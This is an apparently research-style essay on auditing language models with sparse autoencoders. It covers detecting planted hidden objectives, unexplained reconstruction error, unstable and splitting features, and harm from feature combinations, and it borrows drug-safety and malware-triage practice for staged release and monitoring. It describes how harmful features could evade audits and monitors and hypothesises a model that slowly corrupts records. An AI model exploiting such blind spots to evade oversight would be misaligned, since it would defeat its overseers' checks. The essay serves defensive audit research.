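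The planted objectives also suited the method, because the panel models lacked them by design. Many natural hazards would not stand out. If every panel model flatters its users, for example, the atlas may already contain the features responsible, and a new model that flatters its users will look normal. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and also that their evidence is limited to synthetic objectives.

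One experiment came closer to a natural case. In the unmodified Qwen model, the second dictionary contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law and order. Suppressing this group reduced the model's refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. On another set, the share of answers that stressed law and order over individual rights fell from 100% to 42%. Answers to control questions on subjects such as mathematics and recipes hardly changed.

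The group evidently affects how Qwen writes about politics. It lay outside an atlas built from four models trained in the West, but an atlas built from a panel that included models of similar origin to Qwen might have contained it. Whether the framing is harmful is a separate, partly political question. The researchers nevertheless treat anything outside a panel of vetted models as a priority for review.

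This priority would make sense if harmful features were more common outside the atlas than inside it, but nobody has shown that they are. The comparison with the Pfizer drug was reassuring because people had taken that drug in trials without serious harm. Llama, Gemma and the other panel models have no such record, so an auditor still has to test whether a feature they all share is safe.

### What an SAE leaves out

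An auditor who examined every feature in a dictionary would still miss part of the model, because an SAE only approximates each activation vector x. Its reconstruction, x̂, leaves an error of x − x̂. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied these errors in Gemma and Llama models.

They split the error into a part that a linear formula can predict from x and a remainder they call nonlinear error. The predictable share ranged from 15 to 72% across SAEs. The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, which suggests that it contains features a larger SAE would learn. In the middle layers, however, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes, as long as they used the same number of features at a time. SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and produced features that were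 harder to interpret.

The nonlinear error affects the model's output. Engels and colleagues found that both parts of the error worsened next-word predictions in proportion to their size. In the published 2025 version, they also suggest that the SAE itself introduces some of the error, in which case part of it does not correspond to anything in the model. An auditor who trains a larger dictionary of the same kind may therefore never cover the whole model. The atlas has this problem twice, because its second dictionary is also an SAE and leaves its own error.

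Larger SAEs also mostly had large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. The size of the error is fairly predictable, since a linear formula explained 70 to 95% of its variation. An auditor could use such a formula to mark the texts on which the dictionary describes the model poorly, and judge them "inconclusive" even if every listed feature looked harmless.

The auditor could also test the error as a whole by replacing x with x̂ throughout a set of hazard tests. If a harmful behaviour disappeared while the model otherwise worked normally, the error would probably contain something the behaviour depends on. This test needs a suitable control. Engels and colleagues cite a study in which SAE errors harmed a model's predictions more than random changes of equal size did. In later work, the difference vanished when researchers used a more realistic control, a change in the direction from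 one real activation vector to another. Purely random directions may therefore be too gentle a control, making an ordinary disturbance look like a special effect of the error.

### Finding hazards and ruling them out

Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are worth using for audits. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. For the second half of this claim, they cite two large evaluations. In one, across 113 classification tasks, detectors built on SAE features did no better than simple classifiers built on the model's raw activations. In the other, prompting and fine-tuning beat SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. They find the first result unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations.

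Those simple alternatives are less useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, because each needs a concept to start from. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used an SAE to find which properties of an answer predict human ratings in data for training language models. The study found that raters often preferred toxic answers. An unreliable feature does less damage in such a search, because it only suggests a hypothesis. Researchers can then label the answers directly for toxicity and check the pattern without the SAE. Van Esbroeck and colleagues ran a similar check when they produced individual enzymes in separate cells and confirmed that the drug blocked them.

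These arguments support using SAEs to look for hazards, but they give much weaker support for calling a model harmless. The follow-up check removes false alarms but cannot find hazards that the search missed. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" for concepts that researchers could not specify in advance but can recognise and describe once they see them. Their procedure turns each promising feature into a phrase, which researchers then check. That step loses any feature that nobody can describe, however strongly it affects the model.

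An auditor could keep such a feature by investigating its effects instead of its description. For example, if the feature from the lease and the bread recipe changed the model's reports of failed steps, the auditor could test that effect on new tasks without knowing what the feature represents.

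## Whether a feature can be certified on its own

Test results are useful later only if people can tell what they apply to. Aspirin from two factories is the same molecule, so a safety study of one batch also covers the other. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, the same file. But "feature 10,361" is only a position in one SAE's dictionary. If another team trains a second SAE on the same layer of the same model, its feature 10,361 will almost certainly be unrelated, and the first team's feature may have no counterpart in the new dictionary.

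### How many features come back

SAE training starts from random numbers generated from a value called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. For one part of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them across seeds.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on the same text in the same order. They compared features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted 0.7 or more, an angle of up to about 45 degrees, as a match. By this standard, about 52% of the features recurred in at least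 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer.

These percentages depend heavily on the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used three seeds and a smaller model, Pythia-70M. They used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. With 64 features per token, 64% of features recurred in all three runs, compared with 56% at 128 and only 3% at 256. Most features in the last dictionary were hardly ever active, but even among the active ones, only about 16% recurred.

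How many features match also depends on the matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a loose count, which accepts any direction with similarity above 0.7, and a strict one, which also requires the SAEs to agree on what activates the feature. The figures of 30%, 52% and 64% therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

A match seems to mean that two SAEs have found the same feature. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, none of its features matched any in the other. Without the rotation, matched features were active on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

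Gerasimov and colleagues also found that features that rarely recurred were active less often than the recurring ones (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing them did less damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Their automated descriptions were less accurate and more often concerned fragments of words. Features that training with another seed would not produce may therefore be overrepresented among unnamed features, although nobody has measured this directly.

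Taken together, the features that don't recur still occupy much the same region of the activation space in each run. Similarly, two people can locate every point on a sheet of paper using pairs of axes set at different angles. An auditor could certify the whole region instead of each feature. In GPT-2, however, the region effectively took up about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so such a verdict would be almost as broad as one on the entire layer.

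More training reduces the problem but does not remove it. In GPT-2, the share of features that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. For SAEs that penalise activity, as in Templeton and colleagues' formula, the share was only 0.3%. But these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active features, so an auditor who chose them would have more unreconstructed activations to worry about.

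An auditor with only one dictionary can estimate which features would recur. Lim and colleagues built a predictor from six measurements that take little compute, such as how often a feature is active and how close its nearest neighbours are. Given one recurring and one non-recurring feature, it ranked the recurring one higher about 87% of the time. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

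### How one feature becomes several

A larger dictionary often divides a feature into narrower ones, which Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic called feature splitting in 2023. In a very small language model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three. One responded mainly to the digits, another to the letters, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

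In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a first one. The second SAE broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Neither level of detail is obviously correct, and Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs do not find a unique set of basic units.

Splitting can also leave gaps. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for words that begin with S may activate on almost all of them but not on "short", which has its own feature. If the general feature represented a hazard, an auditor who relied on it would miss the cases that the specific feature had absorbed.

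The features in a dictionary also depend on the text used to train it. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues compared two dictionaries for a small chat model, one trained on chat conversations and the other on general web text. Only the first represented the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests with a few clear features.

A limit on the harm a feature may cause is meaningful only for a specific dictionary. Suppose an auditor certifies any feature that raises the rate of harmful answers by less than one in 100,000. A larger dictionary might split a feature that fails this test into four that each pass, although the model has not changed.

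### Convincing features from untrained networks

Researchers could accept several rival dictionaries if they could reliably recognise a good one. Descriptions looked like a promising test, because a dictionary full of features that people can describe seems likely to have captured something the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks that had learned nothing.

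They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They also made versions with random weights, some of which kept the trained word representations at the input and output. As a control, they fed a trained model new random noise for every token, so a repeated word had a different input each time. They trained SAEs on each version with 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 features per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B then described these features and used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens activated them.

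In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. One plausible explanation for the overlap is that text already has the kind of structure an SAE is designed to find. Each word is rare, and a random network transforms it in much the same way every time, so an SAE can find a direction for "cat" even if the network has learned nothing about cats.

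Heap and colleagues found that SAE features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features, meaning those that recur across seeds, also collapsed, even though descriptions could still score well. A high description score alone is therefore no reason to trust a feature, and an auditor should at least check whether the feature recurs when the SAE is trained with another seed.

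Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They first trained four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some of them active far more often than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three only 7 to 9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. This is a problem for an auditor, since a dangerous feature may well be rare.

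The researchers then compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted SAEs did almost as well. Descriptions of their features predicted activity with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. When a single feature had to identify a concept, such as whether a review was positive, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72. On a test of changing one fact about a city while leaving others alone, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

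The restricted directions were only partly random, since they could move by up to about 37 degrees. That is enough for a direction that starts at right angles to a true feature to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning the directions clearly adds something, but most of the usual scores would barely show whether an SAE had learned them well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general.

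### Testing a direction without settling what it is

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a feature can be worth testing even if it isn't one of the network's own units. Paulo and Belrose, whose results raised the problem, still call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Anyone with the model can repeat a steering test with the same direction, layer, strength and prompts, and count the harmful answers. If steering causes the model to explain how to make a poison, that result is valid whether or not another SAE would have found the direction.

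This reply is sound for claims about one direction. It is weaker for the claim that a model is harmless because every feature in its dictionary passed, since that claim assumes that no harm lies between the features or is spread across them. A causal effect also does not show that a direction is a natural unit. In one experiment, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted 328 features as causally important, and it still counted 225 after replacing all the directions with random ones.

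The effect also has to be repeatable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They used three SAEs of 65,536 features each, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Only 25 of the 10,632 features connected with facts about cities shifted the scores in one consistent direction, as did three of the 239 features that were active when the model copied words or applied rules from the prompt.

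Part of this variation is harmless. A feature that helps the model copy words must favour "apple" in one text and "car" in another, so its effect on the scores changes, though its contribution to copying may stay the same. This weaker kind of repeatability is enough for an auditor who measures the rate of harmful answers rather than the exact words. But a result obtained on recipes may not hold for contracts, so the certificate has to state the contexts it covers.

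### What a generated description establishes

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary text and has no dictionary that could change with the random seed. But each description covers a single activation vector, from one token in one passage, so the method provides no lasting feature that a verdict could apply to.

A natural language autoencoder's descriptions are weaker evidence than they look. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards a description if a second model can rebuild the activation vector from it, and that a false description may work just as well. In their hypothetical example, a description states that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the vector. Replacing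 the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording shifted the rebuilt vector.

Some measurements by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method, fit this argument. Šekrst and Geld report that deleting a true claim about the input text damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but false claims on a related subject also improved it. False claims did not become rarer during training. The measurements covered only claims about the text the model had read, which an auditor can check directly. Claims about the model's intentions, which matter more in an audit, remain untested.

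A description can still suggest a useful experiment. In one case, the method indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to say "mouse", turned both versions into vectors and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The steering result shows that the vector influences the rhyme, so a certificate could cite that result and list the description as a hypothesis. Such a check is harder to interpret for a hidden motive, because steering may change the model's behaviour in the expected direction without showing that the description named the right motive.

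### Harm that no single part carries

Each test so far has examined one feature at a time. Pharmacologists know that testing drugs this way can be misleading. Most people who took terfenadine alone tolerated it, the antihistamine whose effect on the heart was missed in early ECG measurements. The enzyme CYP3A4, found in the gut and liver, converts nearly all of the drug into a harmless product before it reaches the heart. The antifungal drug ketoconazole blocks that enzyme. In 1990, doctors reported a patient who had taken both drugs and developed torsades de pointes.

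The size of such an interaction follows from a simple formula. If an enzyme normally removes a share f of a drug and a second drug blocks the enzyme completely, the patient's exposure to the first drug rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

Exposure doubles when f = 0.5 and rises twentyfold when f = 0.95. If the peak concentration also rises twentyfold, a comfortable safety margin of 30 shrinks to 1.5. The first drug is unchanged, and a laboratory that tested it alone would have measured the margin of 30 correctly.

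Attacks on computer networks can also combine harmless parts. An intruder with a stolen password may use the company's own search tool to find contracts, its backup program to compress them and its file-sharing program to send them out. All three programs are legitimate and carry valid signatures, so an analyst who checked each one separately would correctly clear it but miss the theft. Security teams therefore also record which program started which, under whose account and with what data.

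Features could combine in the same way. One feature might make a model less likely to refuse, which does no harm when the user wants a bread recipe. Another might supply chemical detail, which does no harm as long as the model refuses dangerous requests. If h is the rate of harmful answers with the given features steered up, the extra harm from the combination is

h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(neither)

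Suppose the rate is 1% with neither feature, 2% with either one alone and 40% with both. The interaction accounts for 37 of those 40 percentage points, but testing each feature separately would have shown an increase of only one point.

Steering and ablation miss different combinations of features. If harm requires two features together, steering either one alone may do nothing. If either feature is enough to cause the harm, ablating one leaves the other to cause it, so both appear harmless. An auditor who uses both methods will catch many of these cases, but can still miss a pair that causes harm only together, because ablation helps only if the test prompts activate both features at once.

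### Choosing among two billion pairs

A dictionary of 65,536 features contains

65,536 × 65,535 / 2 = 2,147,450,880

pairs. At 2,000 runs per pair, as in the earlier example of a feature panel, testing them all would take 4.3 trillion runs, or about 136 years at a thousand runs a second. Even a test with a specificity of 99.9% would raise about two million false alarms. There are also some 47 trillion groups of three, and harm could involve features from different layers.

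Testing single features on realistic text also tests some combinations of features. If 100 features are active on a token, they form 4,950 pairs, and an auditor who ablates one feature measures its effect in the presence of the other 99. The auditor therefore tests common combinations without having to choose them, but has to search deliberately for rare ones.

Drug developers face a smaller version of the same problem. The 1,958 drugs in the Novartis collection form 1.9 million pairs, and nobody tests them all in people. Developers first test in the laboratory which of a few enzymes and transport proteins remove the new drug from the body, and which of these the drug blocks. If CYP3A4 removes most of the drug, they give it to volunteers with a strong CYP3A4 blocker. If exposure to the drug hardly rises, they can usually skip tests with the many weaker blockers.

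Developers also look for drugs that act on the same function. Nitrates, which patients take for chest pain, raise the level of a messenger molecule that relaxes blood vessels, and sildenafil slows the breakdown of that molecule. Together they can make blood pressure fall dangerously. The two drugs act at different points, but anyone who knew the mechanism would have thought to test them together.

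Hoang and colleagues offer some evidence that a similar approach could work for features. For a task in which the model had to apply labels defined in the prompt, they selected the features active in at least 90% of the examples. Nine features in one SAE met this threshold. Removing them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A dictionary of this size contains about 6 × 10³⁷ groups of nine, and the researchers found an important one with a simple rule about shared activity. They do not report what happened when they removed the nine one at a time, so the result does not show that each would have looked unimportant alone.

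An auditor could, on similar grounds, pair an unnamed feature with features that are often active alongside it, that act on the same later features, or whose strength changes when the auditor steers the unnamed feature. The counterpart of the strong enzyme blocker would be a short list of features that most weaken the model's refusals. Pairing 1,000 unnamed features with 50 such refusal-weakening features gives 50,000 pairs and, at 2,000 runs each, 100 million runs. That is about three-quarters of the 131 million runs needed to screen the whole dictionary one feature at a time.

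This shortcut works for drugs because a few well-studied enzymes account for many dangerous interactions. Nobody has shown that interactions between features are concentrated in the same way. Unnamed features also have no description to suggest a shared mechanism, so the auditor would have to infer one from their activity and effects.

### What a certificate would have to name

A feature can be a stable object if the auditor freezes everything that defines it. A certificate for the feature that responds to leases, bread recipes, code comments and football commentary might contain the following. As before, the figures are invented.

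| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | the hash of the file of weights |
| Dictionary | the hash of the SAE file, and the feature's number in it |
| Layer | the main channel after layer 20 |
| Tested range | strengths up to 120, or 15 times the natural maximum; English prompts in 40 kinds of context |
| Tested with | the 50 features that most weaken refusals, one at a time |
| Finding | no rise of five percentage points or more in the rate of working around permission checks |

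Each entry limits the claim. If the developer trains the model further, the same direction may affect later layers differently, and the certificate no longer applies. Nor does it apply if a user writes in Portuguese, or if a feature outside the list of 50 becomes active at an unusual strength. The auditor should also report how many seeds reproduced the feature, so that readers know whether to expect it in another dictionary.

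Auditors need not always start again when the same model gets a new dictionary. Regulators usually rely on the original drug's safety studies when approving a generic, provided it reaches nearly the same concentrations in the blood. An auditor could similarly apply an old feature's verdict to a new feature if both features had nearly the same direction, were active on the same tokens and had the same effects in a short repeat of the tests. The argument is weaker for features because a generic contains the same molecule as the original drug, while the new feature is only similar to the old one. Nobody has yet worked out how similar the two features would have to be.

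Certifying every feature separately would not certify the model. Suppose all 65,536 features were certified to raise the rate of harmful answers by less than one in 100,000 each. If the effects added up, the total increase could still be as high as 66 percentage points, before counting any interactions. To guarantee a total increase below one in 100,000 this way, an auditor would need a limit of about one in 6.6 billion for each feature, which by the rule of three would take roughly 20 billion harmless trials per feature.

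## Accepting the risk that remains

Nobody will run 20 billion trials on each of 65,536 features. Drug regulators and security teams can't prove that a new compound or an unfamiliar program is harmless either, but they still let people use some of them every day. Somebody has to accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all testing and safeguards. Regulators and security teams accept it in small steps and expect to revise some of their decisions.

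### How a new drug reaches people

The first people to take a new drug get very little of it. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which the agency revised after the death in Rennes, sponsors should work out the highest exposure that caused no adverse effects in animals and the lowest expected to have any biological effect in people. Healthy volunteers normally start below the dose expected to start working. Sponsors usually also apply a safety factor that accounts for how new the substance is, how steeply its effects rise with dose and whether they are irreversible.

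One volunteer takes the drug before the rest of the group. Karakunnel and colleagues describe a 2006 London trial that skipped this step. Six volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells, at the same time and at a dose that had caused no adverse effects in animals. All six became seriously ill and needed intensive care. The reaction was so fast that treating one volunteer first would probably have spared the other five.

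The protocol must also state when dosing stops. In trials with healthy volunteers, it stops if one person has a serious reaction that may be due to the drug, or if two people in the same group have severe but less dangerous reactions. Before the next group starts, a review committee examines the results and writes down its conclusion. The protocol names the committee's members, their roles and their relation to the sponsor.

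If all goes well, the trials grow. The first phase typically involves 20 to 80 volunteers in groups of three to six, the second involves a small number of patients, and the third usually involves a large number in a randomised comparison. The early trials have a good safety record. Karakunnel and colleagues cite an analysis of 11,028 volunteers who took study drugs at Pfizer's own sites between 2004 and 2011, which found 34 serious adverse events, none of them fatal or life-threatening.

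Regulators then approve the drug for a stated use if its benefits for that use outweigh its known risks. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the harm could still, by the rule of three, affect one patient in 1,000. Doctors and companies therefore keep reporting suspected side effects after approval, and regulators can change the prescribing information, restrict the drug or have it withdrawn.

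### Fenfluramine

The appetite suppressant fenfluramine was sold in the United States for 24 years before its effect on heart valves led to its withdrawal. CDC's *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997) gives the history. The FDA approved the drug in 1973 to be taken alone for a few weeks. By the 1990s, many doctors were prescribing it for much longer and together with phentermine, another appetite suppressant. Between 1.2 and 4.7 million Americans took fenfluramine or its close relative dexfenfluramine from 1995 onwards.

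On 8 July 1997, doctors reported 24 women with leaking heart valves who had taken the combination. The FDA wrote to 700,000 health professionals and institutions asking them to report similar cases. By the end of September it had 113 cases that met its definition. These patients had taken the drugs for a median of nine months. Twenty-seven had needed valve replacements, and three of them died after surgery. The manufacturers and the FDA announced the withdrawal of both drugs on 15 September, ten weeks after the first public report.

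Earlier warnings had concerned a different harm. *Fenfluramine*, a review of the drug's history, mentions that doctors reported two cases of high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs in 1981. A 1996 study found that patients with this condition had 23 times higher odds of having taken appetite suppressants, mainly dexfenfluramine, for three months. That year, the FDA approved dexfenfluramine for longer use, while noting that nobody had established its safety beyond one year.

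The valve damage was hard to notice because many patients had no symptoms. In five surveys, doctors using stethoscopes heard a murmur in only 17% of the affected patients. Ultrasound scans of 284 people who had taken the drugs and had no obvious heart disease found valve leaks that met the definition in 32.8%, compared with an expected 5% or less. These surveys had no control groups, and later work gave lower estimates. Rothman, Baumann and colleagues (2000), in *Evidence for Possible Involvement of 5-HT2B Receptors in the Cardiac Valvulopathy*, cite controlled studies that found anything from no significant increase to a substantial one, and an estimate of 35 newly diagnosed cases per 10,000 users over five years.

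At that rate, a trial would have had to follow about 4,300 patients for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Doctors might have attributed a single case to chance, because leaking valves also occur in people who never took the drug. Voluntary reports alone would also have been misleading, because the 113 confirmed cases amount to no more than about one per 10,000 users.

Withdrawing fenfluramine did not undo the harm. *Valvular regurgitation and surgery associated with fenfluramine use* mentions a patient who had stopped taking the drug seven years before doctors identified valve disease that required surgery. The withdrawal also did not cover related drugs. According to *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex*, the fenfluramine derivative benfluorex remained on sale as a diabetes medicine in France, Portugal and Cyprus until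 2009.

### What the safety panel gained

Rothman and colleagues looked for the mechanism by testing drugs that damage heart valves, and others that don't, on 11 receptors for the chemical messenger serotonin. Only the results for 5-HT2B, a receptor present on heart valves, separated the two groups. Fenfluramine itself bound weakly to this receptor. The damage apparently came from norfenfluramine, which the body makes from fenfluramine and which bound about 80 times more tightly. A laboratory that tested only the original drug could easily have dismissed its weak binding.

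The antidepressant trazodone seemed to contradict this explanation, because it is harmless but also has a breakdown product that activates 5-HT2B. Trazodone itself probably cancels the effect, since it blocks the receptor and reaches about five times the breakdown product's concentration. Rothman and colleagues recommended testing all drugs that act on serotonin, and their active breakdown products, for activation of 5-HT2B. The 44-target panel that Bowes and colleagues proposed in 2012 includes this receptor.

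The new panel entry made a later diet drug safer for the heart valves. *Cardiovascular Risks and Benefits of Medications Used for Weight Loss* reports that lorcaserin, which the FDA approved in 2012, binds over 100 times more strongly to a related receptor in the brain than to 5-HT2B, and that no link to valve disease had emerged. But in 2020 the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw lorcaserin because a trial suggested a higher risk of cancer, which the new entry had not helped to catch.

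The entry can also prompt a search for harm before anyone reports it. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* notes that several psychedelics act on 5-HT2B and recommends heart scans in studies of people who take small doses regularly. It treats valve damage in these people as plausible but not demonstrated.

### The same drug under different conditions

Fenfluramine has since returned as a treatment for two severe forms of epilepsy, at lower doses. According to *Interim Results of the US Fenfluramine Oral Solution Cardiovascular Safety Registry Study* (Bass, Morita and colleagues, 2024), American doctors and pharmacies need certification to prescribe or dispense it, and patients have a heart scan before treatment, every six months during it and once afterwards. Between June 2020 and June 2024, 3,563 patients took the drug for a total of 5,611 patient-years, and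 none developed symptoms of valve disease or of high pressure in the lung arteries.

By the rule of three, this excludes a rate of symptomatic disease above about one case per 1,900 patient-years. The manufacturer paid for the study, and the interim report does not yet give the number of cases without symptoms. The European Medicines Agency's *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation* (2026) reports new definite cases of both conditions, possibly related to the epilepsy treatment. An earlier case involved a child on 6.6 mg a day, far below the 40 to 60 mg once usual for weight loss. The agency updated the product information but judged that the benefits still outweighed the risks.

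Fenfluramine's known danger is the same in both uses. The second use is easier to defend because the disease is worse, fewer people take the drug, the doses are lower, and regular scans can find damage before it causes symptoms.

### Provisional verdicts on files

Security teams can treat the email attachment similarly, restricting it instead of releasing or blocking it outright. The analyst can let it run on one machine, under an account that can't install software, read shared folders or reach the network. The analyst also records the file's hash and where it has run. If a later scan finds that the file is malicious, the team can delete every copy and check those machines, but it can't recover a customer list that the program has already sent out.

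Later scans matter because antivirus products keep changing. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) gives new blacklist entries and better detection methods as reasons why VirusTotal verdicts change. Researchers who need reliable labels therefore wait for later verdicts. For *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of files for testing malware classifiers, the researchers retrieved verdicts from about 70 products again at least 90 days after each file first appeared. They also made sure that every apparently harmless file was rescanned after at least 30 days.

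A file that no scanner flags may still be malicious. In *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of macOS programs, 44,457 files had no detections, but evidence later linked some of them to malicious behaviour. After checking for other signs of trustworthiness, the researchers labelled only 25,835 (58%) of the undetected files as harmless with high confidence.

Individual scanners often change their verdicts. In *Maat* (2020), a study of Android apps, almost 85% of the apps had at least one scanner change its verdict between two dates, and 23.4% had at least three. Much of this is noise, since *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* followed the daily verdicts of 65 products on 14,423 files for over a year and found that more than half of the changes reversed the next day. Corrections also go both ways. *LAMDA* (2025) tracks Android apps that scanners first called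 malicious and later benign. None of these figures gives the share of clean overall verdicts that later prove wrong, which an analyst releasing a file would most like to know.

Later scans can measure the errors of an earlier test. Google's system had flagged some programs as suspicious that antivirus products did not detect. Two months later, researchers scanned these programs again with updated products and counted those still undetected as false alarms (Provos, 2008). This gave a false-positive rate below 10%, though the true rate could be lower because some of those programs may have been malware that no product ever detected. When Google asked the antivirus companies directly, they put the figure at about 6%.

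An auditor could reverse this procedure for features by keeping every feature that passed an audit and retesting it whenever a better test appeared. If the auditor checked the new failures for false alarms, the share that failed would give a minimum estimate of how many harmful features the first test had missed. Publishing that share would let readers judge how far to trust the auditor's next clean verdict.

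### What makes acceptance defensible

Five conditions recur in these practices. The last column of the table applies them to an unnamed feature by analogy.

| Condition | New drug | Unfamiliar program | Unnamed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | the review committee, then the regulator | the analyst or security manager | whoever approves the model's release |
| A stated benefit | treatment of a particular disease | the work that needs the program | what the model loses without the feature |
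| Limited exposure | one volunteer, then small groups | few machines and few privileges | few users and few permissions |
| A working detector of harm | examinations, scans and reports | activity logs and later scans | monitoring of the feature and of what the model does |
| A way back | stopping treatment, or withdrawal | deleting the file and restoring the machine | ablation, or a return to an earlier model |

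Naming a decision-maker is the easiest condition to copy. A release manager can't sign off on 30,000 unnamed features one by one, but can sign off on a rule, such as allowing features with inconclusive results only in models that can't make payments. As in a drug trial, the record should include the manager's relationship to the developer and the evidence available at the time.

The benefit of keeping a feature is harder to state when nobody knows what the feature does. An auditor can still measure it by ablating the feature and testing the model on ordinary work. If the model performs as well as before, the developer gains little by accepting the feature's risk. But small losses can add up. If ablating each of 30,000 features lowered accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points, and the losses were additive, ablating them all would lower accuracy by 30 points.

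### Staged release

A developer can limit exposure by giving a new model to a small share of users first. For an unnamed feature, the number of users matters less than the number of conversations in which the feature is strongly active. If that happens in one conversation in 1,000, a first stage of 10,000 conversations includes only about ten relevant ones, and ten harmless results can't rule out a harm rate as high as 26%. A million conversations include about 1,000 relevant ones, and if all of those are harmless, the highest rate that can't be ruled out falls to 0.3%.

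The stage must also last long enough for harm to develop. A two-week trial would have missed most of the heart valve damage caused by fenfluramine. A model could also do slow damage, for example by adding small errors to a company's records that nobody notices until the annual accounts.

The other way to limit exposure is to limit the model's permissions. A model that drafts emails for a person to send can do less harm than one that sends them itself. This protection works even if the auditor doesn't understand the feature, just as a program without network access can't send files out even if nobody has read its code.

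### Monitoring a feature in use

Following one feature while the model runs is cheap. In an ordinary SAE, its strength on a token is

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where x is the activation vector, and the vector wᵢ and the number cᵢ come from the SAE's training. If x has 4,000 entries, this takes about 4,000 multiplications per token, whereas a large model performs billions. A TopK SAE needs more work, because it has to compare every feature in the dictionary.

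A high reading shows that the feature is active but not whether it has caused harm, much as a blood test can detect a drug without showing whether it has damaged a heart valve. At a million conversations a day, the feature in the example would set off 1,000 alarms a day, and reviewers would have no description of the feature to guide them. A second monitor therefore has to judge what the model says and does.

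Drug safety researchers have a simple way to combine the two kinds of record. They call the ratio

(a / b) / (c / d)

the reporting odds ratio. Here a is the number of reports that name both the drug and the symptom, and b the number that name the drug with other symptoms. The numbers c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications* used this and a related method on fenfluramine and found 145 possible side effects, most of them in line with the prescribing information.

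For a feature, a and b would be the numbers of harmful and harmless conversations in which it was strongly active, and c and d the numbers in which it was not. A ratio of 20 would justify an ablation experiment even if nobody could name the feature. A developer that logs all conversations can count the harmless ones, which is an advantage over drug regulators, who receive reports of symptoms but usually none from patients who feel fine. The ratio would still be unreliable if the monitor often misjudged which conversations were harmful.

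### A false tip to the police

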